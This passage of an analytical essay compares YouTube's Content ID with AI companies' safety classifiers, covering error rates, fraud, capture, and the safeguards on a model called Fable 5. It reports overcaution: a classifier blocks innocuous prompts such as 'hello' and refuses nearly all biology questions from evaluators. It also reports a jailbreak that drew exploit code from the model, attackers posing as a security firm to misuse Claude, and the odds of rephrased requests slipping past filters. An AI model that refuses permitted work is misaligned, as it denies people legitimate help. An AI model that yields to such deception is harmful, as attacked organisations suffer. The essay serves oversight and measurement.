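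US copyright terms for this period are so complicated that lawyers would have had to research each work separately. The researchers instead used publication dates, copyright notes from an online library of scores, and GPT-5 with web search. The three methods gave broadly similar results, so errors in any one of them are unlikely to explain the pattern.

### How far the classical results reach

Classical music is probably close to the worst case for fingerprinting. Many pianists have recorded the same sonata from the same score, and their performances can resemble one another far more closely than two pop songs do. Another genre might produce far fewer false matches. The 790 older recordings also came from only three sources.

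The 45.4 per cent is the share of free recordings that Content ID claimed, not the share of its claims that are wrong. The second figure also depends on how much free music people upload. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 music videos uses a free classical recording and the other 99 use commercial recordings without permission. At the audit's rates, a million uploads would produce about 541,000 claims on the commercial music and 4,500 on the free music. Fewer than 1 per cent of the claims would be against free music, even though almost half of the free recordings were claimed. YouTube's low dispute rate and the audit's high error rate can therefore both be accurate.

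The audit did not cover the errors that critics of Content ID talk about most. Its blank videos contained no commentary or parody, so they could not test fair use, and the researchers did not examine uploaders who had bought a licence. Both kinds of error would add to the number of wrong claims, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Takedown notices to Google

Some researchers have instead started with complaints and asked how many were sound. The best-known study, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), examined a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests from an archive of more than 108 million. Nearly all the requests in the archive asked Google to remove links from its web search. The study found that 28.4 per cent of the sample had features that raised clear questions about their validity.

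These questions varied in seriousness. In 4.2 per cent of requests, the page did not contain the work the sender complained about. Other requests concerned possible fair use, had formatting faults or raised complaints outside copyright law. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"* reports that some rights holders were still asking Google to remove links to Megaupload, a file-sharing site, long after it had closed. Removing those dead links would harm almost nobody. The error rate could be anywhere from 4 to 28 per cent, depending on what one counts as an error.

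Google acted on 97.5 per cent of requests at the time. If that rate applied to the sample, Google would have granted about nine in ten of the questionable requests, even if every request it refused was questionable.

The study drew a long and hostile critique, Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*. Google helped pay for the research, although the critique accepts that the company did not control the results. A fairer complaint is that the headline figure combines clerical mistakes with abuse. The critique also objects that the researchers counted mashups, remixes and cover versions as likely fair use without citing supporting court decisions. These works account for 7.3 per cent of the requests, so the headline figure would still be above 20 per cent without them.

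The critique is weaker on statistics. It points out that journalists wrongly reported a review of all 108 million requests, but a random sample of 1,826 is large enough for this kind of estimate. In a separate sample of 1,732 notices about Google's image search, one person in Sweden had sent 52.9 per cent. The critique argues that the researchers should have noticed the skew and drawn another sample, but redrawing a sample because it looks odd would have defeated the purpose of choosing at random. Still, the image results reflect that person's habits as much as they reflect the system.

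People as well as automated systems sent bad notices, and Karaganis told TorrentFreak that human senders "turn out to be even worse on average". According to Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*, automated notices mostly misidentified the work, while small rights holders were mostly wrong about the underlying legal claim. A company that replaced its software with human reviewers might therefore exchange one kind of error for the other.

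Research in this area also tends to be one-sided. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) surveyed studies of excessive removal and noted that many come from academics or advocates with a particular interest in free expression. It called for more data from rights holders and others harmed by online material, including data on material that platforms should have removed but didn't. The Content ID audit is unusual in measuring both kinds of error.

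### What AI companies have published

Most published figures on AI classifiers come from the companies that run them, and they are easy to misread. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the technology site Tech Jack Solutions cited the company's early data that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions led to a fallback, and Fortune (2026) reported an Anthropic estimate of 0.03 per cent of traffic. These figures don't conflict, because the 5 per cent covers fallbacks in general and the 0.03 per cent covers only the safeguard against helping to develop rival frontier models. A session can also contain many requests, so the share of sessions with a fallback will usually be higher than the share of requests that fall back.

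Neither figure is an error rate, because both include requests that Anthropic was right to flag. The mistakes also fall unevenly, which an average doesn't show. Someone who used Fable 5 to plan holidays might never have seen a fallback, while a biologist would have seen them constantly. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the classifier switched models at the start of essentially every session on his account. According to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, it did so in one session when he had typed only "hello!".

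The 85 per cent cut in biology fallbacks that Anthropic announced in August is a relative figure. If Fable 5 had previously fallen back on 1,000 biology requests, it would now do so on about 150. Some of those would be professional research questions that Anthropic still means to block, and others would be mistakes, but Anthropic didn't say how many of each. It also didn't say how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses, only that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Without that number, an outsider can't tell whether the classifier became more precise or just blocks less.

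Anthropic updated its cybersecurity classifier in June, after Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocked this technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also says that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase.

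That episode also shows why misses are hard to count. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In its view, the Amazon technique had reached only into the safety margin. The classifier had missed something it was supposed to block, but an attacker would have gained little.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. The rating depends partly on what other tools can already do, which a plain count of missed requests does not reflect. Finding Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have rated highly in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it.

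Telling users about a block can make mistakes more common. At launch, Fable 5 limited its help with frontier model development without informing the user. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic later said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because attackers can probe it, whereas a hidden one could be aimed more narrowly, with "very few false positives". Anthropic soon decided this was the wrong choice, apologised and made the safeguard visible. It also warned Fortune that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers. But while the safeguard was hidden, users could not report mistakes they didn't know about, so only Anthropic could check how rare those mistakes were.

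OpenAI's help pages acknowledge that its checks flag some users wrongly, but do not say how often.

### A billion requests

Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong almost every time it flags a request, if dangerous requests are rare enough. Suppose a company's users send a billion requests, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and its classifier catches 99 per cent of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag 990 dangerous requests and about 5 million harmless ones.

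| Hypothetical requests | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dangerous | 990 | 10 |
| 999,999,000 harmless | 4,999,995 | 994,999,005 |

The company flags about 5 million requests, but only 990 of them, about 1 in 5,000, are dangerous. Ten other dangerous requests get through. If engineers cut the false positive rate by 90%, about 1 flag in 500 would be right. For half of the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in a million. Content ID has an easier task because copyrighted music is common on YouTube, while dangerous requests are presumably rare.

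The classifier may still be worth using. It makes about 5,050 mistaken flags for each dangerous request it catches, so it does more good than harm if each catch prevents more than 5,050 times the harm of a mistaken flag. If a mistaken flag switches the user to a weaker model, and this costs them the equivalent of 10 cents, each catch must prevent at least $505 of harm on average. If it instead wastes an hour of professional work worth $50, the threshold is about $250,000. A request that might help someone build a biological weapon could meet either threshold, even if the chance of success were small, but an unlicensed song would rarely meet the lower one.

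A safety margin needs a separate calculation, because the company is adding it to a classifier that already catches most dangerous requests. Suppose that widening the margin raises the share of dangerous requests caught from 98 to 99 per cent, but doubles the false positive rate from 0.25 to 0.5 per cent. The company catches 10 more dangerous requests and wrongly flags 2.5 million more harmless ones, or 250,000 for each extra catch. If each mistake costs 10 cents, each extra catch would have to prevent at least $25,000 of harm to justify the wider margin. Widening the margin can therefore be a mistake even when the classifier is well worth having. Anthropic's argument that biological misuse could be catastrophic is a good reason for some margin, but the right width depends on numbers like these.

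The example also assumes that people give up after one block. If someone reworded a dangerous request 100 times and had an independent 1 per cent chance of success each time, they would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and companies watch for accounts that keep trying. But determined attackers are more likely than careless ones to have sent the 10 requests that pass, so catching 99 per cent of requests may prevent much less than 99 per cent of the harm.

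### What outsiders could measure

To audit a random sample of Content ID claims, independent reviewers would need access to the videos and any licences. If about 1 per cent of all claims were wrong, a sample of 10,000 would measure that rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. A result near 0.35 per cent would support YouTube's view that its low dispute rate is reassuring. A result of 5 per cent would mean about 125 million wrong claims a year. Lawyers would disagree about fair use in some cases, so the reviewers should count those separately. They could also sample uploads that received no claim, but they would need to ask whether the rights holder had wanted to make one.

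Reviewers could check an AI company's flags in much the same way, with protections for users' privacy. They could sort a random sample of flagged requests into those that were dangerous, those the company had deliberately included in its safety margin, and those flagged by mistake.

Random sampling would be almost useless for finding what the classifier missed. In the hypothetical example, 10 of the 995 million requests that passed are dangerous, so a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including any of them. Outsiders would have to send dangerous requests of their own and count how many the model answered, much as Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded music of known status. They would need the company's permission, since it might otherwise suspend their accounts, and they could not publish the requests that worked.

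Government testers have already had this kind of access. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before and after the June update, and Anthropic reports that the researchers consider both versions "extraordinarily strong". It would be more useful to know the share of dangerous requests that the classifier caught and the share of harmless ones that it flagged. Both numbers should come from the same test of the same version, because a company can easily improve either one by letting the other get worse.

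## False claims, fraud and other abuse

A false claim can be an honest mistake. YouTube gives the example of a news channel that put public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover into Content ID and ended up claiming other people's videos of it, including NASA's own. The features that let such a mistake spread also attract thieves. A reference file takes almost no effort to submit, and Content ID, as García puts it, takes owners at their word. One file can produce claims on thousands of videos. The claimant starts earning money from those videos straight away, and each claim stands unless somebody objects.

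Often nobody who is told about a false claim has a reason to object. YouTube notifies the uploader, but a fan who uploaded someone else's song knows they don't own it and can't tell whether the claimant does. The musician would know, but YouTube notifies them only if the claimed video is on their own channel.

Outsiders can't easily tell fraud from carelessness. Arnórsson and colleagues found one claimant's name in 19 per cent of the wrongful claims on older classical music in their audit, but that doesn't show whether the claimant knew the claims were wrong. The clearest evidence of intent comes from a criminal case in Arizona.

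### MediaMuv

In 2016 Webster Batista noticed that many recorded songs were earning nobody any money on YouTube. He began uploading them, claimed to own them, and collected the royalties. His *Plea Agreement* (2022) with the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, describes what followed. Early in 2017 he and a partner, Jose Teran, set up a company, MediaMuv. On 13 February Batista emailed YouTube under another person's name, claiming that MediaMuv owned more than 50,000 songs. The company got a contract to use YouTube's content management system, through which rights holders make claims. It also hired another company to help administer the music.

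Batista and Teran looked for Latin music that nobody had yet monetised. These songs had no registered owner to complain, whereas a label that had already registered a song would probably have noticed a second claim to it. The two men paid more than five people a share of the royalties to find and download recordings, and told them to invent record labels for the files. In July 2017 one of the partners forged three contracts with companies that supposedly managed the artists. They sent the contracts to YouTube and to the company administering the music so that both would let them continue, and also sent emails from invented employees.

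The fraud lasted about five years and brought in $23,464,450.35. People complained publicly long before it ended. Phoenix New Times' *Federal Indictment Alleges “YouTube Thieves” Scammed Music Artists* describes a Twitter account that posted 342 tweets about the pair over nearly four years, with photographs of their cars and complaints from YouTube creators. By 2019 the pair were also claiming video game soundtracks.

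A grand jury indicted both men in November 2021, and both pleaded guilty. A federal judge sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison in June 2023 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties*, 2023). That August, the court sentenced Batista to 46 months and ordered him to forfeit a house, a Tesla, a BMW and about $1 million in bank accounts (U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, *Judgment in a Criminal Case*, 2023).

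Roughly 800 artists came forward, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*, and the court ordered the two men to repay them $3.37 million, about a seventh of what the fraud brought in. Other victims may never have learned that their songs had earned money.

### Strikes as a threat

Unlike MediaMuv, which did best when its victims noticed nothing, an extortionist has to get the victim's attention. Formal takedown notices suit extortion better than Content ID claims do, because anyone can send one through YouTube's public web form and a notice can lead to a copyright strike.

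YouTube's *Complaint for Violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2019) accused Christopher Brady, of Omaha, Nebraska, of using copyright notices to demand money from YouTube creators. In January 2019, according to the complaint, Brady used false names to report two videos from each of two Minecraft channels, Kenzo and ObbyRaidz. YouTube removed the videos and gave both channels strikes. ObbyRaidz then received an anonymous message demanding $150 through PayPal, or $75 in bitcoin, and threatening a third strike. Kenzo received a demand for $300, or $200 in bitcoin. YouTube found out only when the two creators went public.

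That summer Brady sent four more notices, against a player called Cxlvxn. To get the videos back, Cxlvxn had to give an address in a counter-notice. Six days later Cxlvxn reported a "swatting", a false emergency call meant to send armed police to someone's home. YouTube alleged that Brady had sent the notices to get the address and had then used it. Whether or not that was true, an uploader who is already being harassed has good reason to fear filing a counter-notice, because it can give their address to the harasser.

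Brady settled in October 2019. In a signed apology quoted by Tubefilter (2019), he admitted sending "dozens of notices to YouTube" with false claims of copyright. He agreed to pay $25,000, which YouTube promised to give to charity. YouTube had traced at least 15 online identities to him, which two Minecraft players probably could not have done themselves.

### Section 512(f)

YouTube sued Brady under section 512(f), which lets victims claim damages from anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents under this section" that material is infringing. The case was fairly easy because Brady had claimed to own videos that other people had made. The provision is much harder to use against someone who owns the copyright but ignores fair use.

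The leading case began in February 2007, when Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her children dancing in the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal, which administered Prince's compositions, had an assistant search YouTube for his songs every day. The assistant checked whether the song was recognisable and whether it was the focus of the video. Universal's guidelines did not mention fair use. The assistant included Lenz's video in a notice listing more than 200 videos, and YouTube took hers down for about six weeks.

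In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a rights holder must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. But a sincere belief that the use is unlawful protects the sender, even if the belief is wrong, so the uploader has to prove what the sender believed. Wilful blindness can also make a sender liable, but only if the sender thought it highly probable that the video was fair use. Lenz, the uploader, had no evidence that Universal thought so. Judge Milan Smith, dissenting in part, would have ruled for Lenz without a trial. In his view, people who make a false statement knowing that they haven't checked it are making a knowing misrepresentation.

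The court also held that Lenz could seek nominal damages, a token sum for someone who cannot show a financial loss. Her case took about ten years to resolve, according to EFF, whose lawyers represented her. Few uploaders would pursue a lawsuit for that long to win a token sum.

Later plaintiffs have mostly done badly. The law professor Eric Goldman, who collects these cases, writes in *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive a Motion* (2026) that courts rarely let one get past the first stage. His list includes a plaintiff who won at trial and on appeal, and another who had to pay the other side $91,000. In January 2026, a California court let a case continue against people accused of lying in counter-notices. One of them had allegedly demanded $9,000 from the man whose videos they had reused. Goldman thinks the facts are too unusual to change the pattern.

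The words "under this section" in 512(f) also limit liability to statements made in the section 512 procedure, and Content ID claims are made outside it. Courts have refused to apply 512(f) to a cease-and-desist letter sent to iTunes and to notices accusing a service of bypassing copy protection. They would probably treat a Content ID claim the same way.

An uploader could still sue under section 512(f) if the claimant later filed a formal removal request. But someone who makes money from false claims can avoid such a suit by releasing any claim that an uploader contests and keeping the rest.

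García notes that other parts of the Copyright Act penalise false copyright notices and false statements in registrations, but not false claims of infringement. Prosecutors charged Batista and Teran mainly with wire fraud, conspiracy and money laundering. These charges work well against a $23 million fraud, but prosecutors are unlikely to bring them over a claim that diverts $50 from one video.

### Limiting who can claim

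YouTube tries to prevent abuse mainly by restricting access to Content ID. About 7,700 partners could use it in the second half of 2023, according to YouTube. In a court filing, YouTube (2022) defended the policy by pointing to Pirate Monitor, a company that had sued for access. YouTube accused the company of widespread abuse of takedown notices, including notices against hundreds of videos it had uploaded itself.

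YouTube based its finding of ten times more attempted abuse through its public web form on its reviewers' judgements. The reviewers decided that 6.17 per cent of the videos reported through the form were targets of deliberate false ownership claims, compared with 0.96 per cent for the Copyright Match Tool, which looks for copies of a channel's own videos, and 0.00 per cent for the Enterprise Webform.

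This comparison leaves out Content ID claims. YouTube defines abuse as a malicious attempt to remove a video, so the definition does not cover MediaMuv, which wanted the videos to stay up and earn money. The figures also include only abuse that reviewers recognised, so Brady's notices would not have been counted when they first arrived.

Even light restrictions seem to help. More than 3 million channels could use the Copyright Match Tool, yet its abuse rate was less than a sixth of the web form's. But restricting access also gives each approved user more power. Brady demanded at most $450 from the two Minecraft players, while MediaMuv passed YouTube's vetting and took millions of dollars. YouTube has staff who look for suspicious reference files, and removing a bad file releases every claim based on it, but this limits the damage only after somebody has found the file.

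The number of partners also understates how many people can make claims, because some partners are distributors that claim on behalf of their clients. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) describes the case of Murphy Campbell, who performs traditional Appalachian songs. In January 2026 she found AI-made covers on her Spotify profile, apparently imitations of her YouTube performances. In March someone calling themselves "Murphy Rider" uploaded videos through Vydia, a music distributor with access to Content ID. The videos never became public, but "Rider" used them to claim several of Campbell's videos. YouTube told her that she was now sharing revenue with the copyright owners of "Darling Corey". Nobody owns the songs, some of which date from the nineteenth century, but Campbell had rights in her recordings of them.

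Vydia released the claims and banned the user. Its founder, Roy LaManna, says that the AI covers and the claims were separate incidents, and that an AI imitation could not have caused a claim because Content ID requires an exact match. He is probably too confident on the second point, since Google's patent describes a stage that recognises the tune of a cover version, and in the classical music audit Content ID often confused one performance with another. He also says, more convincingly, that Campbell had not registered her recordings in the databases that distributors check, so someone else could register them first. MediaMuv exploited the same gap.

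LaManna also said that 0.02 per cent of Vydia's more than 6 million claims had proved invalid. That low rate still amounts to about 1,200 claims.

### Lying to an AI company

An AI company's classifier has no outside claimants, so nobody collects money when it wrongly flags a biologist's question, and there is little reason to cause false flags on purpose. A possible exception is sabotage. Anthropic's classifiers check everything Fable 5 reads, so someone could plant text in a document to stop other people from using the model on it. But most people who abuse AI safeguards try to get past them by disguising a request or lying about who they are.

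In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic believed the hackers worked for the Chinese state. They had told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. Claude could not check this claim, just as Content ID cannot check who owns a song.

Trusted access makes the same lie harder to tell because applicants have to produce evidence. MediaMuv was at most a few weeks old when it approached YouTube, so Anthropic's one-year minimum for small testing firms without an accreditation would have excluded it. But MediaMuv also used forged contracts and invented staff to keep its access to Content ID. Checking documents stops such a fraud only if the AI company contacts the people who supposedly issued them.

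The Vydia case suggests that an honest organisation can also let in a dishonest user. Each organisation in Anthropic's Red Team tier can share its access with dozens of people, so Anthropic depends partly on that organisation's hiring and security. OpenAI's security keys and registered network addresses protect against stolen passwords, but not against an approved user who decides to attack someone.

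To catch that user, the AI company has to watch what its members do. YouTube gets help from victims, such as when the Minecraft players exposed Brady and when Campbell saw the claims on her own videos. A business whose network has been attacked may never learn which model the attacker used, and so which company to tell. That makes it important that Anthropic generally requires members to let it keep their data. Late discovery also does more harm than it does on YouTube. YouTube can release false claims and a court can order repayment, but cancelling an attacker's account does not recover what they have already stolen.

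## Whose interests the systems serve

MediaMuv had to lie to make money from Content ID, but a company with enough influence over the rules can profit without breaking any of them. Capture, the bending of rules towards insiders' interests, requires neither fraud nor bad faith. It can take the form of privileged access, where some people can use the system's powers and others with the same legal rights cannot. Other forms are rules that suit the operator's own business and standards that are too expensive for rivals to meet.

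Calling a rule captured means claiming that its operator would have chosen a different rule if it had nothing to gain. Showing that the operator benefits is not enough, because a good rule can also be profitable. The claim is hard to prove, since nobody can observe what the operator would have done.

### Getting into Content ID

Content ID is the only YouTube copyright tool that lets owners earn money from other people's uploads. The others only help them find and remove copies. According to YouTube's figures for 2025, reported by Arnórsson and colleagues, 7,626 entities had access to Content ID and 4,454 used it. The U.S. Copyright Office put the number of rights holders with access at more than 9,000 in 2020, so access has not widened as the site has grown.

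Applicants for Content ID must own exclusive rights to a substantial body of material that people often upload. YouTube treats a history of valid takedown requests as the main sign that they need it, which favours companies that already pay staff to look for infringements. One commenter complained to the Copyright Office that under this policy "the little guy need not apply".

Smaller copyright owners can go through a distributor, which makes claims for them and keeps part of the money. DistroKid charges $4.95 a year for each single and keeps 20 per cent of the Content ID revenue. TuneCore also keeps 20 per cent but has no separate fee, while CD Baby keeps 30 per cent. The major labels own some distributors. Sony owns The Orchard and AWAL, and Universal, the largest company in the business, completed its purchase of CD Baby's parent company in February 2026, so independent musicians who use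 CD Baby now pay a subsidiary of a competitor.

This helps to explain why 36 per cent of the claims in the audit of Content ID named the three major labels or their subsidiaries, although the labels published only about 8 per cent of the contemporary recordings in the sample.

The fees are not very high. At DistroKid's prices, a musician comes out ahead once a single earns more than about $6.19 a year through Content ID. Many obscure recordings probably earn less than that, but a musician with a modest following could afford the service. Some owners have never heard of Content ID, or are happy for fans to use their music. The researchers therefore do not attribute the whole gap between major and independent labels to exclusion.

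### Why YouTube might admit too few owners

Arnórsson and colleagues built a simple economic model of a platform that decides how many rights holders to admit and how carefully to check their data. They assume the matching software works well, so all errors in the model come from those two decisions.

Suppose a video earns $100 from advertising. YouTube keeps $45 and pays the other $55 to the uploader or, if a small label makes a valid claim, to the label. Admitting the label to Content ID therefore brings YouTube no extra advertising revenue, but gives it more files to process and more disputes to handle. The public may benefit if musicians who get paid make more music, but YouTube does not collect that benefit, so it has a reason to admit fewer labels than would be best for the public.

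The same reasoning applies to checking data. A false claim takes $55 from an uploader who deserved it, while YouTube faces only a possible dispute and some damage to its reputation. If these cost YouTube $1 on average, it has no financial reason to spend more than $1 on preventing the claim. Society would gain $56 from preventing it, or more if the claim would also have blocked the video. The $56 excludes the false claimant's gain, which is a moral choice that isn't part of the model.

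The shares need not be equal. If rights holders receive a fraction α of the advertising revenue r and uploaders would have received γ, a claim changes YouTube's income by:

r × (γ − α)

When α is smaller than γ, YouTube earns more from a claimed video than from an unclaimed one, even if the claim is false. When α is larger than γ, every claim costs YouTube money, which gives it another reason to keep the system small.

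The researchers call their model "intentionally stylized" and did not measure these quantities at YouTube. The result on access depends on their assumption that valid enforcement is worth more to the public than to YouTube. They also assume that unclaimed videos already earn advertising revenue. But if a home video carries no advertisements until somebody claims it, a claim brings YouTube new income, so the company has a reason to admit more owners.

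The point about data has better support. The researchers paid less than $0.50 per composition to have GPT-5 check US copyright status for their audit. A similar check by YouTube could have flagged many of the claims on music whose copyright had expired, though it would not have caught MediaMuv, which lied about ownership.

The researchers acknowledge that opening Content ID to everyone could make false claims more common. One of their suggestions is that YouTube give small copyright owners the matching and reporting tools, but demand stronger proof before letting anyone block a video or take its revenue.

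### Schneider v. YouTube

In 2020 Maria Schneider, a Grammy-winning composer, sued YouTube on behalf of a proposed class of "ordinary" copyright owners. According to Brittain's coverage for Reuters, she argued that YouTube protected record labels and film studios from infringement but tolerated piracy of everyone else's work because it drew in users. She also accused YouTube of making copies harder to find by stripping uploaded files of information that identifies the copyright owner.

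Schneider's first co-plaintiff, Pirate Monitor, dropped out after YouTube accused it of abusing takedown notices. In February 2023 Schneider and two companies asked the court to certify four classes, which would have let them sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. On 22 May the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused "across the board" in its *Order re Motions to Certify Class and Exclude Experts*. One reason, according to ClassAction.org's *YouTube Hit with Class Action Over 'Rampant' Copyright Infringement*, was that copyright claims need individual proof.

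The appeals court declined to intervene, as Cooke (2023) reports in *Long-running YouTube Content ID lawsuit collapses following class action decision*. On 11 June, the day before the trial was due to start, the two sides agreed to end the case permanently.

In *Class Certification Denied Over Rightsowners' Demands for Content ID Access* (2023), the law professor Eric Goldman found it "hard to believe" that the court had not thrown the suit out immediately. US copyright law does not oblige YouTube to offer Content ID to anyone, and the Second Circuit had already held that YouTube could restrict its tools to chosen partners without losing its safe harbour. But the case ended without a trial on whether YouTube had treated small owners worse. Few of them could afford to sue Google over one song, and a class action was the obvious way to share the cost.

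In a filing in another case, Google said that it had offered Content ID to the plaintiff, Athos, in 2015 and that Athos had refused. Seven years later, according to Google, Athos asked a court to make YouTube provide a "non-existent version" of the system.

### The cost of building a filter

A private system can also protect its operator from new competitors. Google had spent more than $60 million on Content ID by 2016, according to *The Need to Regulate DMCA-Plus Agreements* by the law student John Schoppert. A new video site would struggle to pay for a similar system, and even if it could, it would have less advertising revenue to offer rights holders. Schoppert argues that Content ID therefore adds to YouTube's market power. At the time, YouTube had 78.8 per cent of visits to online multimedia sites, while Vimeo, which offered a similar service, had 0.8 per cent.

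Those shares do not show that the filter caused the gap. YouTube was already popular when it introduced Content ID, and a large collection of videos attracts viewers. A small American site can rely on notice and takedown, or license a filter from another company, as YouTube did in 2007. The cost of a filter becomes a serious barrier when rights holders refuse to deal with a site that lacks one, or when the law requires one.

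Google opposed "notice and staydown", which would have required filtering, even though it had already paid for its own filter and the duty would have fallen mainly on its competitors. This is fairly good evidence that Google did not see mandatory filtering as a way to hold back competitors, although it may also have objected because the duty would have covered its search engine and email service. Google may still benefit from the barrier that the cost of filtering creates, even if it did not plan it.

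Schoppert's remedy is a compulsory licence, under which video sites could use copyrighted material on set terms without negotiating with each owner. Smaller sites could then get terms similar to YouTube's without having its bargaining power.

### Help that Anthropic withholds from rivals

Anthropic has a commercial interest in its classifiers for frontier model development. These classifiers restrict help with designing AI chips, preparing the data and software for a model's initial training, and running that training across many machines. Someone who needs this help may well be building a competitor to Claude.

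Anthropic also gave a security reason in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It wrote that it was worried about speeding up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was uncertain how serious this risk was. It added that its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and that the classifiers would enforce the ban against the people most willing to ignore it. In one heading, Anthropic called these measures "competitive use safeguards".

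The restriction would help Anthropic even if the danger were small, because its own researchers can use its best model to build the next one. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, argued that this internal use advances the frontier anyway and increases the imbalance of power.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that the danger was limited in June. The company concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its rate of progress. This does not refute the security argument, because a model can help a rival without replacing anybody. But if the help is modest, both the danger of giving it and the commercial advantage of refusing it are smaller.

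Within days, Anthropic changed what it told its customers. When it released Fable 5 on 9 June, its announcement listed safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the announcement left out the restriction on AI development. Anthropic disclosed that restriction in the 319-page system card. The original text, quoted by Willison (2026), said that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

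Fable 5 would still answer a flagged request, but less well. Anthropic could rewrite the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity as it worked or use a slightly retrained version. It expected the restriction to affect fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, according to the passage Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Readers of the system card could learn of the restriction, but a programmer who received a poor answer could not tell whether Anthropic had weakened it or the model had made a mistake.

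In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Sharon Goldman (2026) collected reactions to the policy. Dean Ball, who proposed the licensed certifiers, called it "secret sabotage" and wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June and revised the system card the next day. Flagged requests now visibly fall back to a less capable model.

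This change lets customers take their work to a rival when Claude will not do it, but it does not remove the competitive benefit to Anthropic. Anthropic later applied similar classifiers to Opus 5.5. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* tells security professionals and biologists who use Opus how to apply for looser safeguards. It mentions no such programme for AI developers, even though some may have safeguards as strong as Anthropic's. Anthropic would find it awkward to vet competitors, but an outside body could do it.

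Anthropic's restriction on distillation protects both its investment and its safeguards. A developer who trains a model on Claude's reasoning may copy some of Claude's abilities without paying for the research, and the copy may lack Claude's safeguards. Users can't ask Claude to repeat its reasoning word for word, but they can ask it to explain a concept or why it did something, so most customers lose little.

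### Evaluators who could not test the model

Fable 5's safeguards also hindered several independent evaluators in June, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Vals AI, which tests models on professional tasks, found that Fable 5 refused nearly every question about biology and cybersecurity. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the model came second with 93 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 had refused. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 56 per cent and the model came 94th.

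The higher score includes another model's answers and the lower one mostly measures the classifier, so neither measures what Fable 5 itself could do. Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the long tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, evaluators had to search separate logs to find out which model had done the work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps some of its reasoning tests secret, declined to run them because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

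There is no sign that Anthropic aimed its classifiers at evaluators. A test question about toxins looks like any other question about toxins, and a general exemption for people who say they are testing would be easy to abuse. A score that includes refusals is also more useful to most customers than one that excludes them.

But Anthropic justifies the restrictions by what the model can do without them, and only evaluators with special access could check that. Anthropic gave some outsiders this access. It describes external testing by METR and the UK AI Security Institute, and says evaluators may receive versions without the usual training against harmful answers. This is again privileged access, because the company decides who may examine the evidence for its policy. An independent body could choose some of the evaluators without making the unrestricted model public.

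### Who is writing the jailbreak scale

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks could become an industry standard. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic says there is no agreed way for developers to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, or for governments to decide when to act. Software security has had a common scale for rating vulnerabilities for years.

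The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. The scores add up to a provisional rating. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools rates zero, regardless of the other criteria.

The companies writing the scale have a stake in the ratings. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to Claude through their cloud services, so they lose business when a government takes it off the market. That had just happened to Fable 5, after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak. Because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, the draft would probably rate that jailbreak at or near zero.

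That rating may well be right, since blocking Fable 5 achieves little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But it is also the rating Anthropic would want, and a government might care about something the scale doesn't measure, such as whether a company's safeguards work as advertised.

Anthropic has not named OpenAI among the partners. Google and Microsoft both publish some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but Anthropic has not named any developer that relies mainly on such models. Such a developer cannot update a classifier on copies that other people are running. If the standard required rapid fixes and round-the-clock monitoring, which Anthropic plans for its own models, these developers might be unable to meet it. The standard might still be justified if their models were dangerous, but they should have a chance to make their case before their competitors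 set it.

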